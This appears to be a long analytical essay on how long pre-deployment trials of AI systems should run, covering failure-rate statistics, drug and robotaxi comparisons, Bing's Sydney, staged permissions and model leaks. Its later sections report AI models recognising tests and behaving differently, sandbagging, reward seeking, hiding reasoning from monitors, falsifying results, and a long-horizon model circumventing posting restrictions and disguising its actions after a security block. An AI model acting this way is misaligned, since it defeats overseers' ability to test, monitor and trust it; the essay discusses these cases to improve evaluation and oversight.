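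A developer would have learned something useful from those four weeks, including which users to watch. But the average participant talked to the chatbot for 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the whole study, which is very little time to become dependent on it. Average use also barely changed from week to week, so the study shows no sign that people gradually used the chatbot more. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that 28 days may be too short to capture longer-term effects or changes in users' behaviour.

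Here the critic has a strong case for a year. However, everyone in the experiment used a chatbot, and a longer study would not have solved that problem. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but the researchers could not tell whether the chatbot was responsible or whether the holidays or the season contributed. To measure dependence, a developer should compare its trial users with similar people who do not yet have access. A three-month trial with this comparison could be more informative than a year-long trial without it.

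An AI agent that works on one project for weeks might gradually drift from its instructions, or build more and more work on an early mistake. METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warned that its current tests are unreliable above 16 hours. Developers can therefore learn little from public measurements about drift over several weeks.

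A ninety-day trial is long enough for thousands of users to run six-week projects at once, but it cannot show what happens in the tenth month of a year-long job. The developer could wait, or it could release the system with a six-week limit on any one task and raise the limit as evidence comes in. I expect most customers would prefer the limit to waiting.

Some events happen only once a year, such as a tax deadline or the close of a company's accounts. A trial from March to May will miss most of them, while a full year includes each one. But a developer can often simulate a date instead of waiting for it. *What do we know about software reliability?* (Jones, 2020) quotes an email from Ladkin that makes this point. He argues that tests before the year 2000 could not by themselves show how a system would behave afterwards, because its environment would have changed, so the tests should be designed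 to cover conditions both before and after the change. An AI developer can likewise give its system last year's tax returns and a clock set to the day before the deadline. This works only for events somebody has thought of, so a year-long trial keeps some advantage for the rest.

### Attackers and very large numbers

Attackers find faults through skill and effort, and an ordinary trial may involve little of either. With GPT-2, Middlebury researchers found out more by deliberately trying to misuse the model than OpenAI did by monitoring public forums. Monitoring the forums for another nine months would have been a poor substitute for asking a second expert group to try to misuse it.

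The same applies to the safeguards on a current system. Forty expert testers working for three months put in as many hours as ten working for a year. If the trial admits only vetted customers, most of them have no reason to attack the system, and extending the trial will not give them one. A longer trial gives outsiders time to invent new methods of attack, which the developer can then test. But outsiders will keep inventing them after the year ends, so the developer needs a way to respond to new attacks no matter when it releases the system.

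Other problems arise only when many people use a system, or when many copies of it affect one another. The Linux maintainers received their 304 critical findings from OpenAI while only a small group of customers had GPT-6 Cyber. If thousands of customers each sent findings, the maintainers might be unable to read them all, even if every report was correct. Copies that share a memory could also pass a false record to each other, and a test of any single copy would miss this.

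Nine more months with 10,000 users would not reproduce the effects of 100 million. The developer would learn more by running very many copies together for a few days in a closed environment. That test would still not show how the public and other companies will react, which the developer can observe only as access widens.

### What the record of new drugs adds

In medicine, serious problems can emerge long after a trial. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the American regulator, the FDA, approved from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 71 (32%) later had at least one safety event. There were 3 withdrawals, 61 new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label) and 59 safety announcements. The median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years.

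The timing suggests that this finding doesn't support a longer trial, though the critic might cite it. Three quarters of the first events came more than two and a half years after approval, so an extra nine months would have caught few of them. A newer group of drugs had problems sooner. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved through a faster route between 2011 and 2020. The FDA took some later safety action on 69% of them, after a median of 2.2 years. Most of these actions added warnings to the label, which Downing and colleagues counted only if they were boxed, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

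Downing and colleagues also found that drugs the FDA approved close to its decision deadline had safety events at 1.9 times the rate of other drugs. Drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer events, perhaps because the regulator can decide quickly when the evidence is clear. If something similar holds for AI, the developer should worry less about a short trial than about one that ends because a deadline has arrived.

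The comparison with drugs has serious limits. MDedge reports that most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. Some of the late discoveries therefore came from treating more people, and an AI developer can get more users in weeks. A developer can also record every session, whereas a doctor may not connect a patient's heart attack with a pill. The developer can then repair or withdraw its system within hours. But most AI trials lack the comparison group that drug trials usually have.

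The 4.2 years also include the time officials took to act. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* looked at drugs that regulators or manufacturers eventually withdrew. For those launched after 1960, the median time from launch was 4 years to the first report of a harmful reaction and 10 years to the first withdrawal. Much of the harm came after somebody had noticed a problem. Even with a longer trial, AI developers would still need to keep looking for problems after release and to decide in advance what would make them withdraw a system.

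### How evidence goes out of date

The early results of a year-long trial may no longer describe the system that the public receives, a disadvantage that a short trial largely avoids. Schäbe and Braband give the example of Ariane 5, a rocket whose first flight failed in June 1996. Its engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4 and cut back on testing because the software had worked well there. But Ariane 5 accelerated faster sideways, which produced a number too large for the software to convert, and both the main and backup computers crashed.

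Schäbe and Braband conclude that a record of successful use counts as evidence only if the conditions remain similar. They add that engineers should usually treat a component as a different one once a bug in it has been fixed. Few AI systems would pass this test after a year, because the developer will have changed the instructions that accompany every request, connected new tools and repaired the model several times.

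Suppose the developer makes a major change after nine months. By the end of the year, users have run 73 million sessions, but only about 18 million with the final version. For any fault the change introduced, the year-long trial provides no more evidence than the three-month one. Brady and colleagues give another reason for caution, showing mathematically that testing removes only as many bugs as it must for the software to pass the tests, and a change in how people use the software can set off the ones that remain.

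AI models are also improving quickly. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmark results into a single index, reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored about 8 points higher than o1, a model from eight months earlier. At that pace, a model that led the field when its trial began would be about 14 points behind after a year and 3 or 4 points behind after three months.

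Rapid improvement in AI models may pose a similar problem. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated that the length of task AI models can complete had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute later put the doubling time at a little over four months, using a stricter success rate. Even at four months, the best models would handle tasks eight times as long by the end of a year-long trial, compared with about 1.7 times as long after three months. Attackers would have those newer models, so a safeguard that withstood every attack in January might fail in December. And if the developer has replaced the model by then, the trial will have tested a system that few people will use.

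Some findings go out of date faster than others. If the developer leaves the model unchanged, early findings about its factual errors will probably hold, while findings about its resistance to attack may be obsolete within weeks. Freezing the system for the whole year, as the critic might suggest, would keep the sessions comparable, but it would also prevent the developer from repairing anything, and the outside world would still change. A better approach is to repeat the most important tests on the final version shortly before release, however long the trial has lasted.

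### When to wait and when to do something else

The entries for number of uses in this table assume the trial with 10,000 users, each running 20 sessions a day.

| What reveals the fault | Three months | One year | What works better than time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of uses | Likely to find a fault that occurs once in 6 million sessions | Likely to find one that occurs once in 24 million | More users, especially those who use the system differently |
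| Growing skill, trust or dependence | Shows early signs | Shows much more, given a comparison group | Recruiting heavy users of the previous model, and following early users after release |
| Slow drift in long tasks | Covers tasks of several weeks | Covers tasks of several months | Limiting the length of tasks at release |
| Yearly events | Misses most of them | Includes each one once | Simulating the dates and the work that comes with them |
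| Attackers' effort | Depends on who is attacking | Adds little with the same participants | More expert attackers, and repeat tests just before release |
| Scale and interaction between copies | Shows little | Shows little more | Short tests with very many copies, then gradual widening of access |
| Concealment by the system | May show nothing | May still show nothing | Tests that the system cannot tell from ordinary use |

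## Choosing the participants and the limits of the trial

Most measures that work better than lengthening the trial depend on who takes part and what the system is allowed to do. The developer has to decide both before the trial starts.

It makes sense to settle the terms of the trial in order: who takes part, in which places or industries, with which tools and permissions, under what monitoring, and how participants report faults. Each choice limits the options for the next. For example, a law firm that must keep its clients' papers confidential may refuse to let the developer read its sessions. A developer that insists on full monitoring would then have no law firms in the trial and would learn nothing about how lawyers use the system.

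### What tight limits cost

Tighter limits reduce the harm that a faulty system can do during the trial, but they also reduce what the developer learns about wide use. For example, if an AI agent can't send email during the trial, it can't send a confidential file to the wrong person, but even 18 million clean sessions give no evidence about whether it would. If the developer allows email in 5% of those sessions and none of them fails, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 in 300,000, based on 900,000 sessions. If a fifth of the public's 2 billion daily sessions then involve email, up to about 1,333 emails a day could still be misdirected. The developer should therefore count trial sessions separately for each permission.

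The developer can restrict an action without forbidding it. For example, the agent can write an email and wait for a person to approve it, which lets the developer see what the agent would have sent. However, people who approve forty emails a day soon stop reading them. The developer can also hold outgoing mail for ten minutes so that the sender can cancel it, which helps mainly with mistakes that somebody notices quickly.

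At the start of a trial, the developer loses less by limiting the number of users than by limiting permissions. Suppose a fault deletes a file in one session in 1,000. On the first day of a trial with 10,000 users, each running 20 sessions, it would delete about 200 files. With 200 users it would delete about 4, and the developer would still have a 98% chance of seeing it at least once. A small group is enough to find common faults, which the developer can fix before admitting the larger group needed to find rare ones.

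The developer with the three-month plan could therefore widen the trial as follows.

| Days | Users | What the agent may do | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 200 | Draft work, with a person carrying out every action | 28,000 |
| 8–30 | 2,000 | Act once a person has approved | 920,000 |
| 31–90 | 10,000 | Act alone where a person can undo the result | 12 million |

This supplies 12.9 million sessions instead of 18 million, so a trial with no failures would put the failure rate below about 1 in 4.3 million instead of 1 in 6 million. Sparing most users the common faults is worth that modest loss of evidence. A more serious limitation is that only the last 12 million sessions show how the agent behaves when nobody approves its actions, and none show what it does where mistakes are permanent.

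### People and places a local trial misses

A trial in only one country or industry may miss faults that appear only in other languages or under other laws, though many developers would like to run one because they can talk to participants and help quickly when something goes wrong. Solaiman points out that large AI companies cluster in Western countries but sell their systems worldwide, and that judgements about acceptable content vary with religion, culture and local law. For example, a filter on sexual content that works as intended in one country may block health advice in another and break the law in a third.

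Vetting participants leaves further gaps. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, gave a capable model to a chosen group of partner organisations. People who use a system at work for a vetted employer are mostly trained adults who could lose their jobs for misusing it. They include few teenagers, few people in a mental health crisis and probably few fraudsters, all of whom will have access after wide deployment.

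Choosing participants at random from the likely users would help, but it would include few people from small groups. If 1% of future users write mainly in Tamil, a random 10,000 will include about 100 of them. A fault that affects one Tamil writer in 100 then has a 37% chance of affecting nobody in the trial. If the developer reserves 300 places for Tamil writers, the chance of missing the fault drops to 5%. Ten reserved groups of this size would use 3,000 of the 10,000 places.

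The developer still has to identify which groups of users to include. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, catalogue known sources of risk in general-purpose AI and suggest using the catalogue as a checklist. For each entry, a developer could ask which kind of user would run into the problem first. They warn that the list is incomplete, so it is worth keeping some places for people who fit no category.

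The developer should also consider the order in which groups join, because the last to join have the least time in the trial. A group that joins a 90-day trial on day 61 has only 30 days, which is too short to reveal a fault that takes six weeks to develop. It makes sense to admit vulnerable people late, after the developer has fixed the common faults. But leaving them out altogether does not protect them, because they will then first use the system at wide release, when nobody is watching them closely.

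Testers who try to make the system do harm need to be recruited separately from other participants and given different limits. According to the Financial Times' *OpenAI’s red team* (2023), OpenAI hired 50 academics and other experts to probe GPT-4 over six months in 2022. One of them, the chemist Andrew White, used the model to suggest a new nerve agent. An ordinary customer probably would not have discovered that the model could do this, and a developer would not want one to try. Testers like White need more freedom than other participants to ask for dangerous things, and closer supervision of what they do with the answers.

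A developer can also offer a prize to attackers who succeed. Agentic Phenomenology's *AGI/ASI Frontiers* (2026), an unofficial news digest, reports that OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that defeated GPT-5.5's biology safeguards on all five test questions. Testing ran from 28 April to 27 July, about the length of the three-month trial. A prize gives people a reason to keep trying. However, the contest's findings are confidential, and if a developer announces that nobody won, readers also need to know how many people tried and for how long.

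### Robotaxis, one city at a time

Companies that run driverless taxis have for years limited where their cars operate. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020 in the suburbs of Phoenix, where the roads are wide and the weather is mostly dry. It later expanded to San Francisco, which has hills, fog and much denser traffic. Its rival Cruise started in San Francisco, at first only at night, and then expanded to Phoenix and Austin.

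A serious fault in Cruise's cars came to light late, in San Francisco, the city the company knew best. In October 2023 a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked and struck her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, so the fault appeared only after a particular sequence of events, which expanding the trial to a new city would not have reliably produced.

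Waymo also found a problem late. In December 2025, after five years of carrying the public without drivers, it announced a software recall because its cars in Austin had driven past school buses that had stopped for children. The school district's bus cameras recorded the violations. Entering a new city can bring in new observers as well as new roads, so an AI developer might look for participants who already keep good records of mistakes, such as hospitals or auditors.

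The comparison is imperfect because a taxi company can keep its cars off streets it has not studied. Limiting the trial of a general-purpose AI system to people in Phoenix would not prevent them from bringing it unfamiliar tasks.

### Sydney, the chatbot that testers complained about

Microsoft tested a chatbot code-named Sydney for more than two years and still launched its successor with a fault that a user had described. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Microsoft said it began testing the chat feature in India in late 2020, using earlier models than those in the launched product.

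On 23 November 2022 Deepa Gupta, a user in India, complained on Microsoft's support forum that the company's chatbot had turned rude after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, it replied that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed". Another user wrote that Microsoft should either remove the bot or fix it completely, according to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney*. Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but Willison (2023) notes that the complaint predates the launch of ChatGPT, and it closely matches what users saw later.

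In February 2023, about eleven weeks after Gupta's post, Microsoft launched a preview of the new Bing with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. The preview soon had testers in more than 169 countries, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023). Within days the chatbot was insulting people, and it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he was unhappily married. Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the model. It limited users to five chats per session and fifty a day, according to Windows Central's *New Bing's 'Sydney' personality was secretly in testing for years by Microsoft*. The limit contained the problem, but until Microsoft relaxed it, the company could learn little more about long conversations.

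The launch may have gone ahead because the complaints never reached anyone who could stop it. The customer service agent who answered on the forum did not understand the post and asked whether it was about Bing. According to Semafor, Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of web services, claimed that nobody had made such a complaint during a year of testing in several markets. He then conceded that the team's analysis seemed to have missed some.

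There is also evidence that some people did know. Bloomberg reports that Microsoft had spent months tuning its models to fix aggressive responses of this kind. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more serious claim in a New York Times report republished by the NZ Herald. He said he had been told that Microsoft started a test in India without approval from the joint safety board that reviewed new models for Microsoft and OpenAI. According to him, the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and did nothing to prevent the wider launch. Microsoft says the board began its work in 2021 and reviewed GPT-4.

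Microsoft denied this, saying that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an investigation that The New Yorker published in April 2026, and says Microsoft has since confirmed that it tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. If so, its denial was wrong about the model. That does not prove Kokotajlo's second-hand account of the board, and it remains unclear which model wrote the replies to Gupta.

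Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said after the launch that such problems "would be impossible to discover in the lab". *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes a similar argument by his colleague Yusuf Mehdi as an example of a careless attitude to testing. The two men had a point about the limits of lab testing, but Microsoft had already tested Sydney outside the lab, and at least one user had found the problem. Extending the trial by a year would have been pointless unless somebody with the authority to act on the reports read them.

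### A way to report faults

A trial needs a reporting channel that works even when the system is at fault. Bloomberg describes a user who asked Sydney how to give feedback. Sydney reportedly replied that it did not learn or change from feedback and was "perfect and superior". The developer should therefore let participants reach a person without going through the chatbot, and that person should know about the trial and understand the participant's language. If the participant agrees, the report should include the full session, because a fault like Sydney's may not make sense from the last message alone.

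Participants also have to know that they are in a trial. Madhyamam reports that the Indian users did not know they were using GPT-4. Such users cannot agree to the risk, and they may not report a serious fault because they mistake it for an ordinary annoyance.

The developer can test the reporting channel before relying on it. A few participants could file 50 invented reports of serious faults, and the developer could count how many reach the people who will decide on wide deployment. If only 20 arrive, the channel is losing 60% of what participants send. Even if participants reported every fault they met, a trial of 18 million sessions with no reported failure would then provide only as much evidence as about 7.2 million sessions with no lost reports. Many people will close the window and say nothing, so the developer needs monitoring as well.

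### Harm inside the trial

A trial can also do harm if confinement fails. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes incidents from the company's limited internal release, to its staff, of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one case, the model had instructions to share its results only inside the company, but the public instructions for the task told participants to post their results on a public site. The model followed the public instructions and spent about an hour getting past the restrictions that blocked it from posting. In another case, it tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. When a security check blocked the attempt, it disguised what it was doing and tried again.

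OpenAI's earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, so the old limits had seemed adequate partly because no model had tried hard to get past them. This is a reason to retest the limits with each new system, even if they have worked for years.

The first case did little harm because the model had published a useful technique. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people in the public contest had already seen it, and several later record-breaking entries built on the technique. If the model had published a customer's medical records instead, OpenAI could not have recalled those either.

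OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks, and built a monitor that evaluates the whole sequence of actions. Its earlier controls evaluated actions one at a time, but a series of steps that each look acceptable can lead to something the user would never have approved. The monitor can pause a session and prompt the user to review it.

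OpenAI tested these safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

This is good evidence for starting with a small, closely watched group, since OpenAI's existing tests had missed these failures. The evidence that the repair worked is weaker. OpenAI does not say how many sessions its staff ran or how many unwanted actions the monitor missed, so outsiders cannot calculate a bound on the rate of missed actions. It also tested the safeguards on the kinds of incident that had inspired them. It made the first version of the monitor deliberately cautious and has since been adjusting it to interrupt people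 less often, so results from the early weeks may not describe the monitor its staff use now.

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) recommends several layers of protection so that a developer never relies on just one. It gives the example of an American bomber that broke up over North Carolina in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more, and only the fourth, a switch, prevented an explosion. Because a single event can disable more than one layer, the number of layers can overstate the protection. If an AI trial keeps its access limits and activity logs on a server that the agent can alter, one mistake could remove both.

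### When confinement ends by accident

People can also end a trial's confinement by leaking the model. When Stable Diffusion's weights leaked 12 days after its hosted release, Stability AI could no longer choose when the public got the model. In the worked example of a trial with 10,000 users, a leak on day 12 would come after only 2.4 million of the planned 18 million sessions. Anyone with a copy could then remove the system's filters and run it without the developer's monitoring.

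Solaiman considers it unreliable to restrict a downloadable model to approved people, because researchers share files. Keeping the model on the developer's servers is safer, since the developer can close an account. Approved users may still lend their passwords or show others their screens, so the developer cannot be certain who is taking part.

A developer that wants the option of a full ninety days should therefore give trial participants access through its servers and let only a few staff copy the weights. It should also decide in advance what to do after a leak. If it started the trial to give software makers time to repair their products, it should warn them on the day of the leak, because they no longer have the time they were counting on. The developer can continue the trial to find faults in the hosted version, but the trial no longer keeps the model from anyone who wants to misuse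 it.

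## When the system may behave differently because it is on trial

Even a well-run trial can mislead a developer if the system behaves better during the trial than it will afterwards. Any estimate of a failure rate from clean sessions depends on the system treating the public as it treated the testers. But a system could recognise the trial and have a goal its developer did not intend, which it could pursue more freely after wide deployment. Such a system would have a reason to behave well until the trial ends, because the developer would retrain it or cancel the release if it misbehaved. A sound system would also behave well, so more months of clean results would not help the developer tell the two apart.

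The philosopher Nick Bostrom first set out this argument in full in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he called the moment when the system stops cooperating the "treacherous turn". In his version, the system cooperates while it is weak and turns against people once it is too strong for them to stop. A weaker system could still behave well only for the length of a trial, if it could recognise the trial and had something to gain by waiting.

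Suppose a developer believes before the trial that there is a 90% chance its system is sound, a 9% chance it has an open fault that causes one failure in a million sessions, and a 1% chance it is hiding a fault until release. After 18 million clean sessions, the developer can almost rule out the open fault, because it should have caused about 18 failures. But a sound system and a concealing one would both have produced a clean record, so the odds between them are still 90 to 1. The probability of concealment has risen slightly, from 1% to 1.1%, and it would still be 1.1% after the critic's year and 73 million clean sessions.

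Extending the trial is more useful if the system recognises it only some of the time. Suppose the system identifies 90% of the trial's sessions as tests and behaves in the rest as it would after release. Only 1.8 million of the 18 million sessions are then informative, so the trial could not rule out about 3,300 failures a day at 2 billion sessions a day. A year-long trial would cut that to about 820. The critic's case therefore depends on how often the system recognises the trial and how it behaves when it does.

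### How well models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models. Two of the co-authors are from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The researchers collected 746 records of AI sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model to say which were which. Questions that worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another, so the researchers first chose up to five questions for each model, from a pool of 20, that together best brought out its ability to tell tests from real use.

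Li and colleagues' main measure, AUROC, is roughly the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session. Guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. They also cite an earlier benchmark where scores reached 0.95 for tasks in which the AI acts as an agent.

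These scores measure how well models recognize a test when asked directly, so they probably overstate how often models notice one unprompted. The scores are also reliable only if the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked.

Another approach is to count how often a model mentions a test, unprompted, in its written reasoning. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in up to a third of its runs on tests of covert misbehaviour. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported a rise from 20% to 80% during training, in the system card (the safety document published with a model) that Li and colleagues cite. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that the growing ability of OpenAI's models to recognise tests complicated the results of a study Apollo did with the company in September 2025. In May 2026, Apollo assessed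 Meta's Muse Spark and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen up to then. These counts are probably too low, since a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

### Whether models act on what they recognise

A model that recognises a test may still give the same answers it would have given otherwise, so showing that recognition changes behaviour takes a different kind of experiment. The best-known one came from the same 2025 project, in which Apollo and OpenAI studied scheming, where a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, not to break rules secretly, then tried them on 26 tests that differed from the training. Apollo Research reported that covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

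Some of that improvement may exist only in tests. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that the models often reasoned that they were being tested, and that the researchers found this awareness itself reduced scheming. A developer who saw only the drop from 13% to 0.4% could not tell how much of it would remain after wide release.

Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment* quotes o3's reasoning after it read a memo saying that the company would not deploy models that did extremely well at AI research. The model concluded that this was a trap and that the instructions were "likely part of an alignment test". The memo gave o3 a reason to underperform, but the reason was so convenient that it also revealed the test.

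A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. It may act recklessly because it believes the files are fake and nobody will be hurt, or it may exploit the scoring instead of doing the task. Apollo found strong evaluation awareness in an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and signs that it was deliberately underperforming, though its published summary does not say that one caused the other. A developer should therefore be wary of both good and bad results from an obvious test.

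### How far the sceptics are right

Recognizing a test is often harmless. In 2024 Claude 3 Opus found an odd sentence in a pile of documents and said somebody might have put it there "to test if I was paying attention". Nothing suggests that it was hiding anything. OpenAI said in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, published with the 2025 study, that it had no evidence that its deployed models could suddenly "flip a switch" and begin seriously harmful scheming. This is a good reason not to treat every mention of a test as a sign of scheming. The lack of evidence is less reassuring for a new and more capable system, because a developer would not expect to see evidence of a well-hidden fault before release.

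Sceptics can also point out that present models often misbehave in plain view. Apollo found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sometimes falsified data, pretended to have finished tasks and denied what it had done. The long-horizon model that OpenAI gave to its staff spent an hour getting past restrictions while the company was recording its actions. Models this careless are unlikely to keep up a deception for three months, so ordinary trials remain useful for them. But a list of caught models leaves out any that hid their misbehaviour successfully. Apollo also reports that visible misbehaviour is becoming rarer in leading models, which could mean that they behave better or are better at giving graders what they want.

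The strongest answer to this concern is that a trial using real work is harder for a system to recognise as a test than a benchmark is. Li and colleagues compared real sessions with tests, whereas a system on trial would have to distinguish an accountant's spreadsheet in the trial from one a month after release. Models also mistake real work for tests. When Li and colleagues asked six models two general questions about conversations from real coding work, about half of the answers labelled the conversations as tests. A system that made this mistake after wide deployment would often keep behaving well because it would act as if it were being watched.

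Developers can make the trial more realistic by giving the trial version the same name, instructions and tools as the version they plan to sell. They cannot remove every difference, because press reports will announce the release and some opportunities exist only once millions of people have the system. A realistic trial therefore protects well against a system that judges each session on its own, but less well against one that keeps track of its wider situation.

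### Evidence that does not depend on the calendar

A developer worried about concealment can look for evidence that distinguishes a sound system from a concealing one. Tests built from real usage are the easiest place to start. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI ran it through a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

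A test of this size can be more informative than a much larger trial. If a system detected that it was on trial in 99.9% of the 18 million sessions in the worked example, only 18,000 would show how it behaves when it treats the work as real. A test with 54,000 tasks that it treated as real would supply three times as many cases, and the developer would not have to wait for users.

However, developers need to check whether the system does take replayed tasks for real work. Li and colleagues replayed real conversations with the last few messages rewritten by a new model, much as OpenAI does when it simulates a launch. Even after they replaced the last nine messages, the original model's style still affected how much the conversation seemed like a test. Developers should measure how often a system mistakes replayed work for a test, and report that rate beside the result. The Codex tasks also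 came from OpenAI's own operations, so they are weak evidence of how the system would behave with members of the public who make quite different requests.

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it works. Li and colleagues review several studies that found activation patterns distinguishing tests from real use. In some of these studies, strengthening or suppressing such patterns changed safety-relevant behaviour, which is further evidence that a model's behaviour depends partly on whether it detects a test.

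A developer could use this method by running the same tasks twice, once normally and once with the pattern suppressed. If failures rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, the model's recognition of the test may have been hiding about 95% of them. Suppression may also disturb unrelated behaviour, so the developer would need to investigate the rise before calling it concealment. If the failure rate didn't change, the developer could be somewhat more confident in the trial's results, but not certain, because the model may have other ways of recognising a test.

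Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it for signs of bad intent, but this evidence may be getting weaker. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. Astra also broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, so these results do not show that it hid anything without being told to. Still, a lack of suspicious reasoning is weaker evidence of good intent in Astra than in Sol, and OpenAI concluded that developers need methods that go beyond reading a model's reasoning.

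Training records are useful because they show what the developer rewarded, however well the model behaves on trial. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its answers, and the developer can keep the tasks, answers and rewards. An assessor can search them for cases in which hiding a mistake earned more than admitting it. OpenAI has already found a similar problem in GPT-5.6 Sol, which began during training to leave instructions advising future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

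Apollo reported in July 2026 that the reinforcement learning used on commercial models makes them more reward-seeking, meaning more inclined to do whatever they believe the grader rewards. This matters for the treacherous turn because a reward-seeking model can pass a trial without any long-term plan. It may behave well because it expects to be graded, and stop behaving well when it no longer expects that. Training records can show the pressure towards such behaviour, but they can't show what the model learned, since models sometimes learn things nobody meant to teach.

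A developer can also compare behaviour before and after access widens. Suppose monitors flagged one session in 100,000 during the trial. In the first week of wider access, the original 10,000 users run 1.4 million sessions, so the monitors should flag about 14. If they flag 40, something has changed. The comparison works best with the original users, because new users bring new kinds of work, which would raise or lower the count even if the system behaved the same way.

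This is the most direct check for a treacherous turn, but it detects the turn only after it has begun. It is suitable where people can undo the harm and the developer has a rollback ready, but not where a single failure would be a disaster. A first week without incidents also proves little about a system that is waiting for something else. After the incidents with its long-horizon model, OpenAI similarly concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers should combine testing with close monitoring and the ability to pause or reverse a release.

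### Apollo's four months inside OpenAI

A pilot assessment that began in late 2026 is meant to draw on several of these kinds of evidence. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published on 16 November, announced that six Apollo staff would work within OpenAI for four months. They will look for subversion, by which Apollo means a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that align and control it or its successors.

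Apollo Research had set out its approach six weeks earlier in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). It argued that a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence to continue building advanced AI safely, and that these claims belong in any safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

| Claim | Evidence an assessor could use | What could make it unreliable |
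|---|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developers | Training data, rewards and the model's reasoning during training | The model may have learned something that the rewards do not reveal |
| Strong tests and expert attacks suggest no tendency towards subversion | Results of existing tests, and new ones by the assessor | The model may recognise the tests |
| The model never attempted subversion during internal deployment | Monitoring records of real work by staff | Monitors may have missed an attempt |
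| Monitors would detect subversive reasoning | Trials of the monitors themselves | The model may leave the relevant reasoning out |

The claims depend on one another. Records that show no attempts during internal deployment are weak evidence unless the monitors would have caught an attempt, and OpenAI's findings about Astra make that harder to establish. OpenAI would also struggle to make the claim about internal deployment for its long-horizon model, which disguised what it was doing after a security check blocked it. A model that behaves well because it is being watched would undermine the claim about training the least, and Apollo will assess that claim first.

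Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims, under publication terms quoted by the blogger thezvi. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. But Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and how the missing evidence limits its conclusions. This right is valuable because readers could otherwise mistake a question Apollo couldn't investigate for one it had answered favourably.

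According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, three other organisations will do related work: METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's own monitors may have missed, Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the models' internals.

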